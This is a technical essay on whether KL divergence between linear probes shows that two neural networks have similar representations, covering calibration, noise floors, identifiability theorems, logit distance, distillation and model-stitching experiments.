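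Matching the regularization of two probes should mean using the same procedure, not the same value of $\lambda$. One option is to whiten each layer first, transforming its activations to have equal variance in every direction. Two layers related by an invertible linear map then differ only by a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change the weight decay penalty. But whitening also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise, so $\lambda$ still needs tuning on held-out data.

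One could also limit the rank of the probe's weight matrix, as Hewitt and Liang did. Multiplying $W$ by $A^{-1}$ doesn't change its rank, so the limit preserves the invariance that weight decay breaks. In their experiment, it also raised selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 while lowering accuracy by only 0.2 points. A rank of 10 would probably be too low for 1,000 ImageNet classes, but one could test higher limits.

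### The effect of confidence

Two probes can rank the labels identically and still get a score well above zero. Suppose that one probe gives an image the logits (2, 0, 0) and another gives it exactly half of each, (1, 0, 0). The softmax turns these into

$$P = (0.787,\ 0.1065,\ 0.1065), \qquad Q = (0.576,\ 0.212,\ 0.212).$$

Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.099 nats, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.112 nats. If the same relation holds for every image, either probe's logits can be calculated from the other's, so their outputs contain the same information and the score comes entirely from a difference in confidence.

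Temperature scaling removes this kind of difference. It divides all of a classifier's logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out labelled data. If one probe's logits are always half another's, its best temperature is also half as large, and the rescaled probabilities are identical.

A linear probe trained to convergence on plenty of data should need little correction, because it can already rescale its logits by changing its weights. Overfitting, weight decay and early stopping create the need for correction. At the final layer, however, KLAS decides which networks to join by comparing the outputs of the networks' own classifiers, which reflect everything that affected confidence during the original training.

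Image models differ considerably in calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured an error of 0.094 for ConvNeXt and 0.038 for a vision transformer on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was underconfident, whereas older networks tend to be overconfident. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that models trained on ImageNet labels were slightly underconfident, while CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, were overconfident. It also found ConvNeXt better calibrated than a vision transformer, the reverse of the order in *Beyond Overconfidence*. Calibration evidently depends on how a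 particular model was trained, so architecture doesn't reliably predict it.

Calibration can vary between layers too. In *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024) attached a classifier to each layer of MSDNet so that the network could stop early on easy images. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error increased with depth. In a vision transformer with similar classifiers, early layers were sometimes confidently wrong, even on a simple photograph of a snake. However, the researchers trained the classifiers together with the networks, so linear probes on frozen layers may behave differently.

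Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues (2022), in *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling*, used probes on frozen layers. They learned a multiplier for each probe's logits and summed the scaled logits into one prediction, which was more accurate and better calibrated than the final layer's prediction with temperature scaling. The multipliers also reflect how useful each layer is to the combined prediction, so they don't measure how miscalibrated each probe was. To compare two probes, one would have to fit a temperature to each separately.

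Temperature scaling doesn't always work well, though. Hekler and colleagues found that it reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the vision transformer, but helped only a little for Swin, the family on which KLAS reports its largest gains. More flexible corrections, which can adjust high and low confidence by different amounts, worked better on all the architectures. On badly corrupted images, every correction they tried made one model, EVA, less well calibrated.

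The data used to fit the temperature also matter. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain scans, fitted temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68 on its validation images, which multiplies the logits by about 1.5 to 1.7. This reduced the calibration error in eight of nine runs. But it did not improve the cross-entropy on the test images, because the validation images were easier and the correction made the models too confident. For the divergence score, one should therefore fit the temperatures on images as hard as those the score averages over.

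Even perfect calibration would not make the score independent of accuracy, because it removes only the differences in confidence that accuracy does not justify.

### The noise floor

Two probes trained on the same layer may give different outputs. The divergence score between them is a noise floor. If two different networks have a score at or near this level, it may reflect only variation in the probes.

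It is not enough to retrain the probe with a new random seed. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so probes that converge on the same images should give the same predictions, and the floor will be close to zero. This test detects incomplete training but not the effect of which images happened to be in the training set. To measure that, one can divide the training images into two halves, A and B, and compare two scores:

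- the score between a probe on the source trained on A and a probe on the same source layer trained on B
- the score between the probe on the source trained on A and a probe on the target trained on B.

Both scores compare probes trained on different images, but only the second involves two networks. The difference between the two scores is therefore a better indication of how much the networks differ than the second score alone.

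A standard large-sample approximation gives a rough estimate of the floor. If the probe's form is correct and there is no penalty, the expected KL divergence between probes trained on two independent samples is roughly the number of free parameters divided by the number of inputs in each sample. A ten-label probe on 512 units has 9 × 513 = 4,617 free parameters. With 50,000 training inputs, the floor is about 0.09 nats, nearly as large as the divergence from halving the logits in the example above. For a 1,000-label probe on 1,024 units, the number of parameters is close to the number of ImageNet training images, so the approximation is no longer reliable and the floor has to be measured.

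Noise is a particular problem for the ratio in KLAS because its denominator compares successive blocks of one network, which may differ only slightly. Suppose the measured numerator is 0.30 nats and the measured denominator is 0.05 nats, so the ratio is 6. If noise contributes 0.04 nats to each, the ratio without noise is 0.26/0.01 = 26, so KLAS would rank the join far too favourably.

### Which of these checks KLAS includes

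Sanyal and colleagues report only one control for the probes, retraining on shuffled labels. They give no scores for repeated probes on one layer or for an untrained network. They do not state whether the probes were trained with weight decay, and they compare the probabilities without calibrating them.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the probes had converged because accuracy levelled off. But accuracy depends only on which label ranks first, so it can level off while the logits are still growing. Cross-entropy on held-out images would be a better check. They also criticize cascades for depending on confidence that is "poorly calibrated in low-entropy regions", meaning where a network is very sure, but their own score depends on the same kind of probabilities.

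These omissions don't mean that the 0.84 correlation between the KLAS ratio and accuracy loss arose by chance. Random variation in the probes would normally weaken such a correlation, but a systematic effect could strengthen it. If probes become more accurate and more confident with depth, the score will partly track depth, which also affects how well a join performs. Recalculating the correlation with calibrated probes would show how much of it depends on confidence, and would require no new joined networks.

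## Why close output distributions can hide different representations

If two probes are well trained and calibrated, and noise contributes almost nothing to their divergence score, a low score shows that their predictions agree closely. Whether close predictions imply similar activations is a mathematical question, and researchers have answered much of it for a network's last hidden layer. If two networks output exactly the same probabilities and there are enough labels, a linear map relates their last hidden layers. But when the KL divergence between their outputs is tiny but not zero, there may be no linear map that relates those layers even approximately.

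### What exactly equal outputs imply

Most classifiers and language models end with a softmax over linear scores. In such a network, let $h(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer, which has $m$ units, and let $w_k$ be the weight vector for label $k$. The logit for label $k$ is $w_k \cdot h(x)$, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_k(x)$.

A second network has the same labels and width, with activations $h'(x)$ and weight vectors $w'_k$. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier theorem, known as linear identifiability. If the two networks give every label the same probability on every input, there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that $h(x) = A\,h'(x)$ for all inputs.

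The theorem requires one of the networks to satisfy a diversity condition, which means that its activations over all inputs and the differences between its weight vectors must each span all $m$ dimensions. The second requirement ensures that every direction in the layer affects some probability, and it takes at least $m+1$ labels. A language model such as GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens and layers of roughly a thousand units, has plenty of labels, unlike a typical ten-class image classifier.

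The proof is short. Pick a reference label, 0, and take the logarithm of the ratio between another label's probability and the reference label's. The denominators of the softmax cancel, which leaves

$$\ln \frac{p_k(x)}{p_0(x)} = (w_k - w_0)\cdot h(x).$$

If the probabilities are equal in both networks, so are these log-ratios, and $(w_k - w_0)\cdot h(x) = (w'_k - w'_0)\cdot h'(x)$. By diversity, one can choose $m$ labels whose weight differences are linearly independent. Stack those differences as the rows of a square matrix $D$, and the other network's as the rows of $D'$. Then $D\,h(x) = D'h'(x)$, and since $D$ is invertible,

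$$h(x) = D^{-1}D'\,h'(x).$$

The matrix $A = D^{-1}D'$ is the same for every input. It must be invertible, because otherwise the activations $h(x)$ could not span all $m$ dimensions. If the networks have biases, the same steps give an affine map, which also adds a constant vector.

A simple example has one unit and two labels. If the two weights differ by 2 in one network and by 6 in the other, equal probabilities require $2h = 6h'$, so $h$ is always three times $h'$.

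Separately trained networks never agree exactly, so comparing them requires a measure of how close to linear the relation between two layers is. Nielsen and colleagues use the mean canonical correlation. They take a weighted sum of the units in each layer, choosing the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. This is the first canonical correlation. The next comes from the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier pair, and so on until there are $m$ correlations. Their average is 1 if an invertible affine map relates the layers, and 0 if no weighted sum in one layer correlates with any in the other. Unlike CKA, this average does not change when a layer is stretched more in some directions than in others.

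### A tiny divergence with rearranged classes

The proof fails at the step that takes logarithms if the probabilities are close but not equal. Probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ are both negligible, but their natural logarithms differ by 9.2, and the activations depend on the logarithms.

Nielsen and colleagues formalized this weakness by proving that, for any positive KL divergence, however small, there are two networks whose average divergence is below it, but no linear map relates their last layers. They start with a network whose weight vectors all have the same length and whose activations for each input are closest in direction to one label's weight vector. They build the second network by exchanging the weight vectors of some labels, then moving the activations so that each input keeps its angle to the vector of its own top label. Finally, they lengthen all the weight vectors in both networks.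 As the vectors grow, the probability of each network's top label approaches 1, so the divergence approaches zero, while the activations stay the same.

A small example shows how this works. Two networks classify cats, dogs, cars and ships, and each has two units in its last layer. All images of a class produce the same activations:

| Class | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
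| Dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Car | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The weight vector for each label points the same way as the activations for that class and has length $s$. For an image of a cat, both networks give "cat" a logit of $s$ and "dog" a logit of 0. Network A gives "ship" 0 and "car" $-s$, while network B gives "ship" $-s$ and "car" 0. For all four classes, both networks predict the correct label and differ only in which wrong label is the least likely.

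| Length $s$ | Probability of the correct label | Average KL divergence (nats) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 0.129 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.00045 | 0.5 |

At $s = 10$, when shown a cat, one network gives the label "ship" a probability about 22,000 times as high as the other does. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 10, but KL divergence multiplies it by the label's probability, which is at most 0.000045. In the earlier example, a label with a probability of 1% dominated the score because only one of the two probes gave it almost no probability. When both do, even a very large ratio between their probabilities adds little to the score.

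No affine map can turn network A's activations into network B's. In network A, the midpoint of cat and car and the midpoint of dog and ship are both at the origin. Affine maps preserve midpoints, so the two would still coincide after the map, but in network B they are at (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The mean canonical correlation is 0.5 because the direction that separates animals from vehicles is the same in both networks (correlation 1), while the directions at right angles to it are uncorrelated (correlation 0).

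Stitching also fails because of this mismatch. For network B's classifier to get all four classes right, the midpoint of cat and car and the midpoint of dog and ship would have to land on opposite sides of a diagonal line, which is impossible if the midpoints coincide. An affine stitching layer can place any three classes correctly but not all four, so the joined network is at most 75% accurate if the classes are equally common. The two networks are therefore incompatible under affine stitching, even though both classify perfectly and their KL divergence is 0.00045 nats. Neither layer has directions that don't affect its probe's output, so this failure differs from those in which the target relies on such directions.

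The general proof uses images near the border between two neighbouring classes. The second network rotates one class's activations by 90 degrees and leaves the other's unchanged, so images with almost the same activations in the first network are far apart in the second. No continuous map, linear or nonlinear, can separate them this way.

In a simulation of their construction, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the weight vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. They also proved that if each input has only one correct label, both networks in such a pair can have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero, so low training loss cannot guarantee similar representations either.

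### How often trained networks behave this way

The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not that training tends to produce them. To test for the effect in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a last layer of two units, so that the arrangement of the classes was easy to plot. Each class formed a cluster. Trucks and automobiles were neighbours in every run, but other neighbours changed. In one network the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between these two networks was 0.55, although their test losses were nearly equal (1.19 and 1.18).

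This is good evidence that equally accurate networks can arrange their classes differently. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was not small. It was 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, compared with 2.3 nats from a completely certain prediction to a uniform guess over ten classes. The two-unit layer also makes rearrangement more likely, because ten clusters in a plane have to share a small number of neighbouring positions, whereas a wider layer has room to put every class near all the classes it resembles.

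Another experiment suggests that wider networks agree more. The researchers trained small networks, each with two units in the last layer, to classify points in a plane by their angle. They used twenty random starts at each of five hidden-layer widths from 16 to 256 and kept only networks with more than 90% accuracy. With six classes, 16 of the 20 narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest passed.

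The outputs were compared using a new distance based on the variance of log-probabilities, which gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. Wider networks had a smaller average distance between their outputs and a smaller average dissimilarity between their last layers. Both measures also varied less between pairs of networks. The trend was the same with four classes.

Unlike KL divergence, this distance limits how dissimilar the layers can be. On a scale where 1 means no similarity, their dissimilarity is at most $2m$ times the distance. With two units ($m = 2$), this bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.25. The two CIFAR-10 networks had a distance of about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

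### The logit distance

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler measure with the same advantage. Subtract the average logit from each network's logits for an input, so that they sum to zero, and call the resulting lists $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$. The squared logit distance is the average over inputs of their squared difference:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \, \|u(x) - u'(x)\|^2.$$

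One can calculate the logit distance from the output probabilities alone, because centred log-probabilities equal centred logits. Unlike KL divergence, it is a true distance, since it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It weights every label equally, however improbable.

For the cats and ships above, the squared logit distance between the two networks is $2s^2$. As $s$ increases from 3 to 10, this distance rises from 18 to 200, while the KL divergence falls from 0.129 to 0.00045.

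A small logit distance does guarantee that the last layers are nearly linearly related. If both networks have $m$ units in their last layer and meet the diversity condition,

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the variance of one network's logits across inputs in the direction where they vary least, excluding directions in which they cannot vary. (Formally, it is the $m$-th largest eigenvalue of the logit covariance matrix.) With 50 units, $\mu = 2$ and a squared logit distance of 10, the mean canonical correlation must be at least 0.9. If the network hardly uses one of its dimensions, $\mu$ is close to zero and the guarantee is useless. In the cats and ships example, $\mu$ is $s^2$, so the bound is 0 at every length, while the true mean canonical correlation is 0.5.

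A related theorem applies to linear probes. Suppose a linear probe on one network's last layer gives exactly the right probabilities for some concept, such as the colour of a bird's crest. Then the best linear probe for that concept on the other network has an average KL divergence from those probabilities of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}c^2 d_{\text{logit}}^2$, where $c$ depends on how large a combination of the network's weight vectors is needed to build the original probe. Networks with a small logit distance therefore share the concepts that linear probes can read, including concepts that are not among the labels.

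### What a minimum probability buys

KL divergence can control the logit distance if no probability is too small. Nielsen and colleagues assume that both networks give every label at least some fixed probability, the floor, on every input. If the floor is below one third,

$$2\,d_{\text{KL}} \;\leq\; d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\leq\; \frac{4\,(\ln \text{floor})^2}{\text{floor}}\; d_{\text{KL}},$$

where $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence. The left-hand inequality needs no floor, so a small logit distance always implies a small KL divergence.

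Only the right-hand inequality could justify a KL-based score, but its factor is huge. With a floor of 0.001, $(\ln 0.001)^2$ is 47.7 and the factor is about 191,000. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats, which most people would consider very small, then guarantees only that the squared logit distance is at most about 1,900.

For ten labels, that limit is no tighter than the one the floor already implies. If every probability lies between 0.001 and 1, each log-probability can differ by at most 6.9 between the networks, so the squared logit distance cannot exceed 10 × 47.7 = 477. The limit from KL divergence is tighter only when the divergence is below 0.0025 nats.

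The floor has to be lower when there are more labels. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so the floor can be at most 0.001, and only if both networks give every label the same probability on every image. A floor of one in a million is more realistic for a network that is often confident, and it makes the factor about 760 million.

The bound cannot be tightened much. With two labels, the distributions (0.002, 0.998) and (0.001, 0.999) have a KL divergence of 0.00039 nats but a squared logit distance of 0.24, which is about 620 times as large. This ratio grows roughly in proportion to one over the probability floor. Nielsen and colleagues show that the same happens with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so making the measure symmetric does not help.

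Lee and Kondor's approximate theorem does not solve this problem, because it assumes that the logits are close, not just the probabilities. It bounds the average squared error of a linear map by the squared difference between the logits, divided by the square of the smallest singular value of one network's output matrix. In the cats and ships example, both quantities are $2s^2$, so the bound is always 1. The activations have length 1, so a map that sends everything to zero also meets this bound. The KL divergence can be made arbitrarily small without lowering the bound.

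### Students that match their teacher's answers

Knowledge distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), gives a practical test. The usual training loss is the KL divergence between their output distributions. Nielsen and colleagues compared this loss with two alternatives, the squared logit distance and the sum of absolute differences between logits. They trained five teachers and five students per teacher.

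The experiments used three datasets. The synthetic one has seven classes arranged in interleaved spirals, and its networks have two units in the last layer. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and its networks have 50 units in that layer. SUB contains generated images of birds from 33 classes, and its networks have 10 units there. Each bird also has one of 33 marked attributes, such as a particular crest colour, and the researchers trained the teachers to represent these attributes as well as the classes.

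| Data | Student's training loss | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Mapping error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.580 | 49.5 |
| Synthetic | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.515 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.763 | 0.66 |
| Birds | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 | 3,100 |
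| Birds | Squared logit distance | 92% | 0.99 | 1.6 |

The mapping error measures how far the student's activations, once multiplied by the matrix $D^{-1}D'$ from the identifiability proof, are from the teacher's. It is averaged over the possible choices of labels and is zero only if the two networks have identical output distributions. The teachers' accuracies were 99.9%, 54.0% and 91%. Students trained on absolute logit differences had mean canonical correlations of 0.999, 0.767 and 0.99.

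On the bird data, a student can lose information about the attributes without losing its own accuracy. Linear classifiers recovered the attributes from the teacher's last layer with 92% accuracy, but from students trained on KL divergence with only 6%, where guessing would give 3%. For students trained on logits, the classifiers' accuracy was 72% with squared differences and 75% with absolute ones.

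The logits can carry this information because there are more classes than units. If the teacher meets the diversity condition, its 33 logits determine all ten of its activations, including those that encode the attributes. Much of the information that distinguishes one attribute from another may be in the logits of species to which the teacher assigns very low probability, and KL divergence gives those species almost no weight.

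Another experiment varied the width of the students' last layer from two to ten units. Students trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy with only three units, and adding more hardly improved attribute recovery. Students trained on logits needed six units to match the teacher, and their attribute recovery kept improving as the layer got wider. Telling the species apart evidently takes far fewer dimensions than the teacher uses, and training on KL divergence does little to make a student copy the rest.

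On the synthetic and bird data, the students trained to minimize KL divergence had representations less similar to their teacher's than the students trained on logits did. But they also ended up with a higher KL divergence from the teacher. Part of the gap in similarity may therefore come from how easy each loss is to minimize, rather than from how much representations can differ when the loss is low. A cleaner comparison would match the students on KL divergence before comparing their layers.

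Nielsen and colleagues note that some studies report strong linear similarity between networks trained only with cross-entropy, which is closely related to KL divergence. Since a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that similarity, something else must produce it, perhaps the early stages of training. Nielsen and colleagues also point out a drawback of the logit distance. If the teacher's logits for unlikely labels are mostly noise, a student trained to match them will learn the noise.

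### From last layers to probes

The theorems are about the last hidden layer, while the divergence score usually compares earlier layers. But a linear probe with a softmax output has the same form as a classifier's output layer. If we treat an intermediate layer as $h(x)$ and the probe's weights as the vectors $w_k$, the results above that depend only on this form still hold.

The positive theorem therefore applies to probes that agree exactly, if the two layers have the same width and the probes' weight differences span the full representation space. ImageNet's 1,000 labels are enough for a pooled layer of up to 999 channels, but not for the 1,024-channel blocks of Swin's base version. KLAS also joins networks of different sizes, whose blocks often differ in width. One version of Nielsen and colleagues' canonical-correlation bound allows different widths, but most of their results require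 equal widths. If there are too few labels, equal probe distributions determine only the part of each layer that affects the probes' outputs.

The negative result also applies here, and training the probes makes the problem worse. In the cats and ships example, a probe can separate the classes perfectly, so without a penalty its weights keep growing as training continues. Training both probes for longer could lower the divergence score from 0.129 to 0.00045 nats without changing either network or making the two any more compatible.

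How much this matters depends on the number of labels. If each class occupies roughly a single point in a layer of $m$ units, an affine map can move up to $m+1$ points in general position to any locations. With ten classes and hundreds of units, a stitching layer could therefore undo a rearrangement of the classes, and the greater danger is information that the probes don't detect. For next-token probes, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens far exceeds the width of the layer, so two layers can arrange the tokens in ways that no affine map reconciles, even when the probes depend on every direction in the layer.

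The link between the outputs and the rest of the network does not carry over from the last layer to earlier ones. At the last layer, the only remaining computation is applying the weight vectors, so knowing the logits means knowing everything the network does with that layer. At an earlier layer, the experimenter adds the probe, and the network's own later layers are nonlinear. Even if two probes agree exactly and an affine map relates the two layers, the map may be slightly wrong in directions to which the later layers are very sensitive. Equal final outputs also don't imply that earlier layers are linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

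The divergence score could use the logit distance instead of KL divergence, computed from the same stored probabilities. That would restore a guarantee when the distance is small and the conditions hold, but a large distance would be hard to interpret. The two probes from the earlier example, with logits of (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), differ only in confidence, yet their squared logit distance is 0.67. Calibration would remove that difference, but the logit distance would still give full weight to labels that almost never appeared with similar inputs in a probe's training data, and the logits of those labels are noisy.

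One can measure the canonical correlations between the two layers directly instead of inferring them from outputs. This requires no labels but many more inputs than units, because with too few inputs almost any two layers appear perfectly correlated.

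## What joining two networks shows about their representations

Stitching tests more directly whether the target can use the source's activations, and a low divergence score is meant to predict its outcome. Sanyal and colleagues define functional similarity by whether the joined network preserves the target's behaviour. Premises 3 to 5 say that the two layers hold the same task-relevant information, that a simple map relates them, and that the target's later layers work on the mapped activations. A successful join seems to support these premises, but not conclusively, because joins can also succeed when the two networks rely on completely different features of the input, or when the mapped activations look nothing like the target's own.

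### Early results

In 2021, two groups independently reported joining separately trained networks with little loss of accuracy. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations, using six architectures, including a vision transformer. Joining a pair raised the error by at most about three percentage points, whichever layer they chose. On ImageNet, they fed the outputs of early layers from networks trained without labels into the later layers of a network trained with labels, and the error rose by at most five points.

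Some joins even improved the target, as when early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000. Sources with random weights did badly, particularly at later layers, which suggested that the stitching layer was not simply learning the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues took these results as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They also wrote that two networks of the same design with very different representations would fail to join, but later experiments contradict this.

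Csiszárik and colleagues found that the map between two networks that worked best for the task was not the one that best reproduced the target's activations. Under task loss matching, joined ResNet-20 networks kept nearly all of the target's accuracy at most layers and 80% of it at the worst one. Direct matching did much worse at several layers. In a ten-layer network, they then trained a stitching layer on the task and tracked CKA, a similarity index, between the mapped activations and the target's own. On average, CKA fell as the predictions improved. The squared distance between the two sets of activations also grew, but this was unavoidable because training started from the map that minimized it.

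### Joins between distant layers

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every block of a source network to every block of a target network, for all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was high whenever the source's block was at least as deep as the target's, relative to the length of each network, however far apart the two were. Even activations from near the end of one network could enter another near its beginning. If stitching measured similarity, layers at similar depths should have joined well and distant layers badly.

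They offered two explanations. A late layer may still carry everything needed to identify the class, which is all the joined network has to pass on. Or the stitching layer may produce activations that the target would never produce itself but that happen to lead to the right label. To test the second explanation, they measured how far the mapped activations were from the target's own. The distances were usually larger than under direct matching, but the difference was not large or consistent enough to settle the question.

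Balogh and Jelasity found much clearer evidence for the second explanation. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, varying only the random initialization within each group. They initialized every stitching layer by direct matching on 100 images. For task loss matching, they then trained the stitching layer for 30 epochs, and they used the joined network's relative accuracy to measure how similar the two layers were.

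The first check was to join layers of the same network. Every layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer, and when a layer is joined to itself, direct matching starts from the identity map, which changes nothing. The second check was to join different networks of the same design, where a layer's best match should be the layer at the same position. The table gives the share of layers for which each measure picked the correct match.

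| Measure | Same ResNet-18 | Same ViT-Ti | Different ResNet-18s | Different ViT-Tis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching, accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, fitting error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Random guess | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Each ResNet has eight blocks and each transformer has twelve, so the first two figures correspond to 51 of 80 ResNet layers and 29 of 120 transformer layers. For each remaining layer, task loss matching gave a higher similarity score to some other layer than to the layer itself.

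The other layer's advantage may have been small. Many joins between distant ResNet layers were as accurate as the join of a layer to itself, and when several scores are close to 100%, a few test images can decide which is highest. But a measure that gives nearly every pair the same high score is no more useful for telling layers apart than one that ranks them wrongly.

Every measure did poorly on transformers when the layers came from different networks. Even CKA found the right layer only about a third of the time. A weighted version of canonical correlation scored exactly at chance for both designs, the same as always choosing one layer.

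### Activations that the target never produces

Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures of task loss matching to mapped activations outside the range the target normally produces. For example, suppose the target's later layers depend only on the sign of a unit that is always +1 or −1. A stitching layer that outputs +50 or −50 can get every label right, even though the target has never processed such values. The task loss doesn't penalize this, because it depends only on the final prediction.

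To detect such activations, they built a separate detector for each layer. It was a classifier that took the layer's normal activations as input and predicted the class of the image. They then fine-tuned it so that a quantity called energy would separate the normal activations from those that the network produced on a collection of unrelated images. For logits $z_k$, the energy is

$$E = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

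Logits of (8, 0, 0) have an energy of −8.0 and logits of (1, 0, 0) have an energy of −1.6, so energy is low when the detector gives some class a large logit. Fine-tuning makes energy low for familiar activations and high for unfamiliar ones.

Finally, Balogh and Jelasity ran the detector on the mapped activations. They report the probability that a random mapped activation has a higher energy than a random normal one. This probability is 0.5 if the detector does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the two kinds of activation perfectly.

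Under task loss matching, many values were close to 1, while the joined networks were mostly very accurate. The exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. Some layers had abnormal activations even when joined to themselves with a stitching layer that started as the identity map. Under direct matching, only inaccurate joins had abnormal activations.

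Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching as a measure of similarity. In a further test, they measured the functional difference between two layers by how much linear probes on them differed in accuracy. The rank correlation between this difference and the accuracy of direct matching was between 0.86 and 0.98 across three datasets and two designs. This is encouraging for predicting joins from probes, but half of the tests compared layers at different depths, where probe accuracy and the success of a join may both vary with depth. The measure also treats two equally accurate probes as equivalent, whatever features they use.

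They also conclude that the success of practical applications of stitching, such as SN-Net, is "not necessarily due to some underlying similar representations". This applies equally to KLAS, so the accuracy of its joined networks doesn't confirm the claim that low divergence indicates similar representations.

The evidence is limited to image classifiers, and the detectors were trained only on CIFAR-10. Extending the study would take a lot of compute, since the table alone required 22,880 stitching layers and the whole project took more than 1.5 years of GPU time.

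### Joining networks that use different information

Normal-looking activations would still not prove that two networks use the same information. To test this, one needs networks whose features are known in advance, which Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, obtained by colouring the backgrounds of MNIST's handwritten digits. They made several versions of the data:

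- In the correlated version, each digit always has its own background colour, so either colour or shape identifies the class.
- In the digit version, colours are random and the label is the digit.
- In the colour version, digits are random and the label is the colour.
- In the colour-only version, the images contain a plain colour and no digit.

A network trained on the digit version has to rely on shape and one trained on the colour version has to rely on colour, but both classify the correlated images well. Smith and colleagues joined ResNet-18 networks trained on the different versions. They trained and tested the stitching layer on correlated images, as someone with only that dataset would. They called a join compatible if it was at least as accurate as the target network alone.

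The colour network was compatible with the digit network at all five positions tested. At the first position, the joined network was 99.9% accurate, compared with 97.8% for the digit network alone. By the usual interpretation of stitching, the two networks have similar representations, even though one learned to ignore what the other uses.

The colour network still saw the digits, so Smith and colleagues ran another experiment to rule out the possibility that information about shape had passed through its layers unused. They trained a source on plain colours and a target on ordinary grey digits, then used only plain colours to train and test the join. The images contained no shapes, yet accuracy was 100% at every position, compared with 99.0% for the grey-digit network on its own task. The stitching layer had learned to turn each colour into activations that the target classifies as a particular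 digit.

A source with random weights also reached 100% on the plain colours, because ten colours are so easy to tell apart that untrained layers keep them separate. The result of Bansal and colleagues' control, in which untrained sources did badly, therefore depends on how difficult the task is. Anyone who uses stitching as evidence should repeat the control on their own data.

Next, Smith and colleagues replaced the source network's activations with random data. They drew a random vector for each class, added random noise to make thousands of variants, and fed these to the stitching layer. The joins were fully compatible with the digit network. To test whether the results depended on simple data, they repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and other large datasets, including Stylized ImageNet, which alters the texture of photographs so that a network has to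 rely more on shape. The table gives the percentage of inputs classified correctly when the join comes before each block or before the final classifier. The last column is the accuracy required for compatibility.

| Source and target | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise to ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
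| ImageNet to bird song | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet to Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized to ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The bird song network had learned to recognize ten species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Smith and colleagues fed it activations from photographs in ten ImageNet classes and trained the stitching layer so that each of the bird song network's ten outputs stood for one of those classes. The networks were compatible only when joined immediately before the final classifier.

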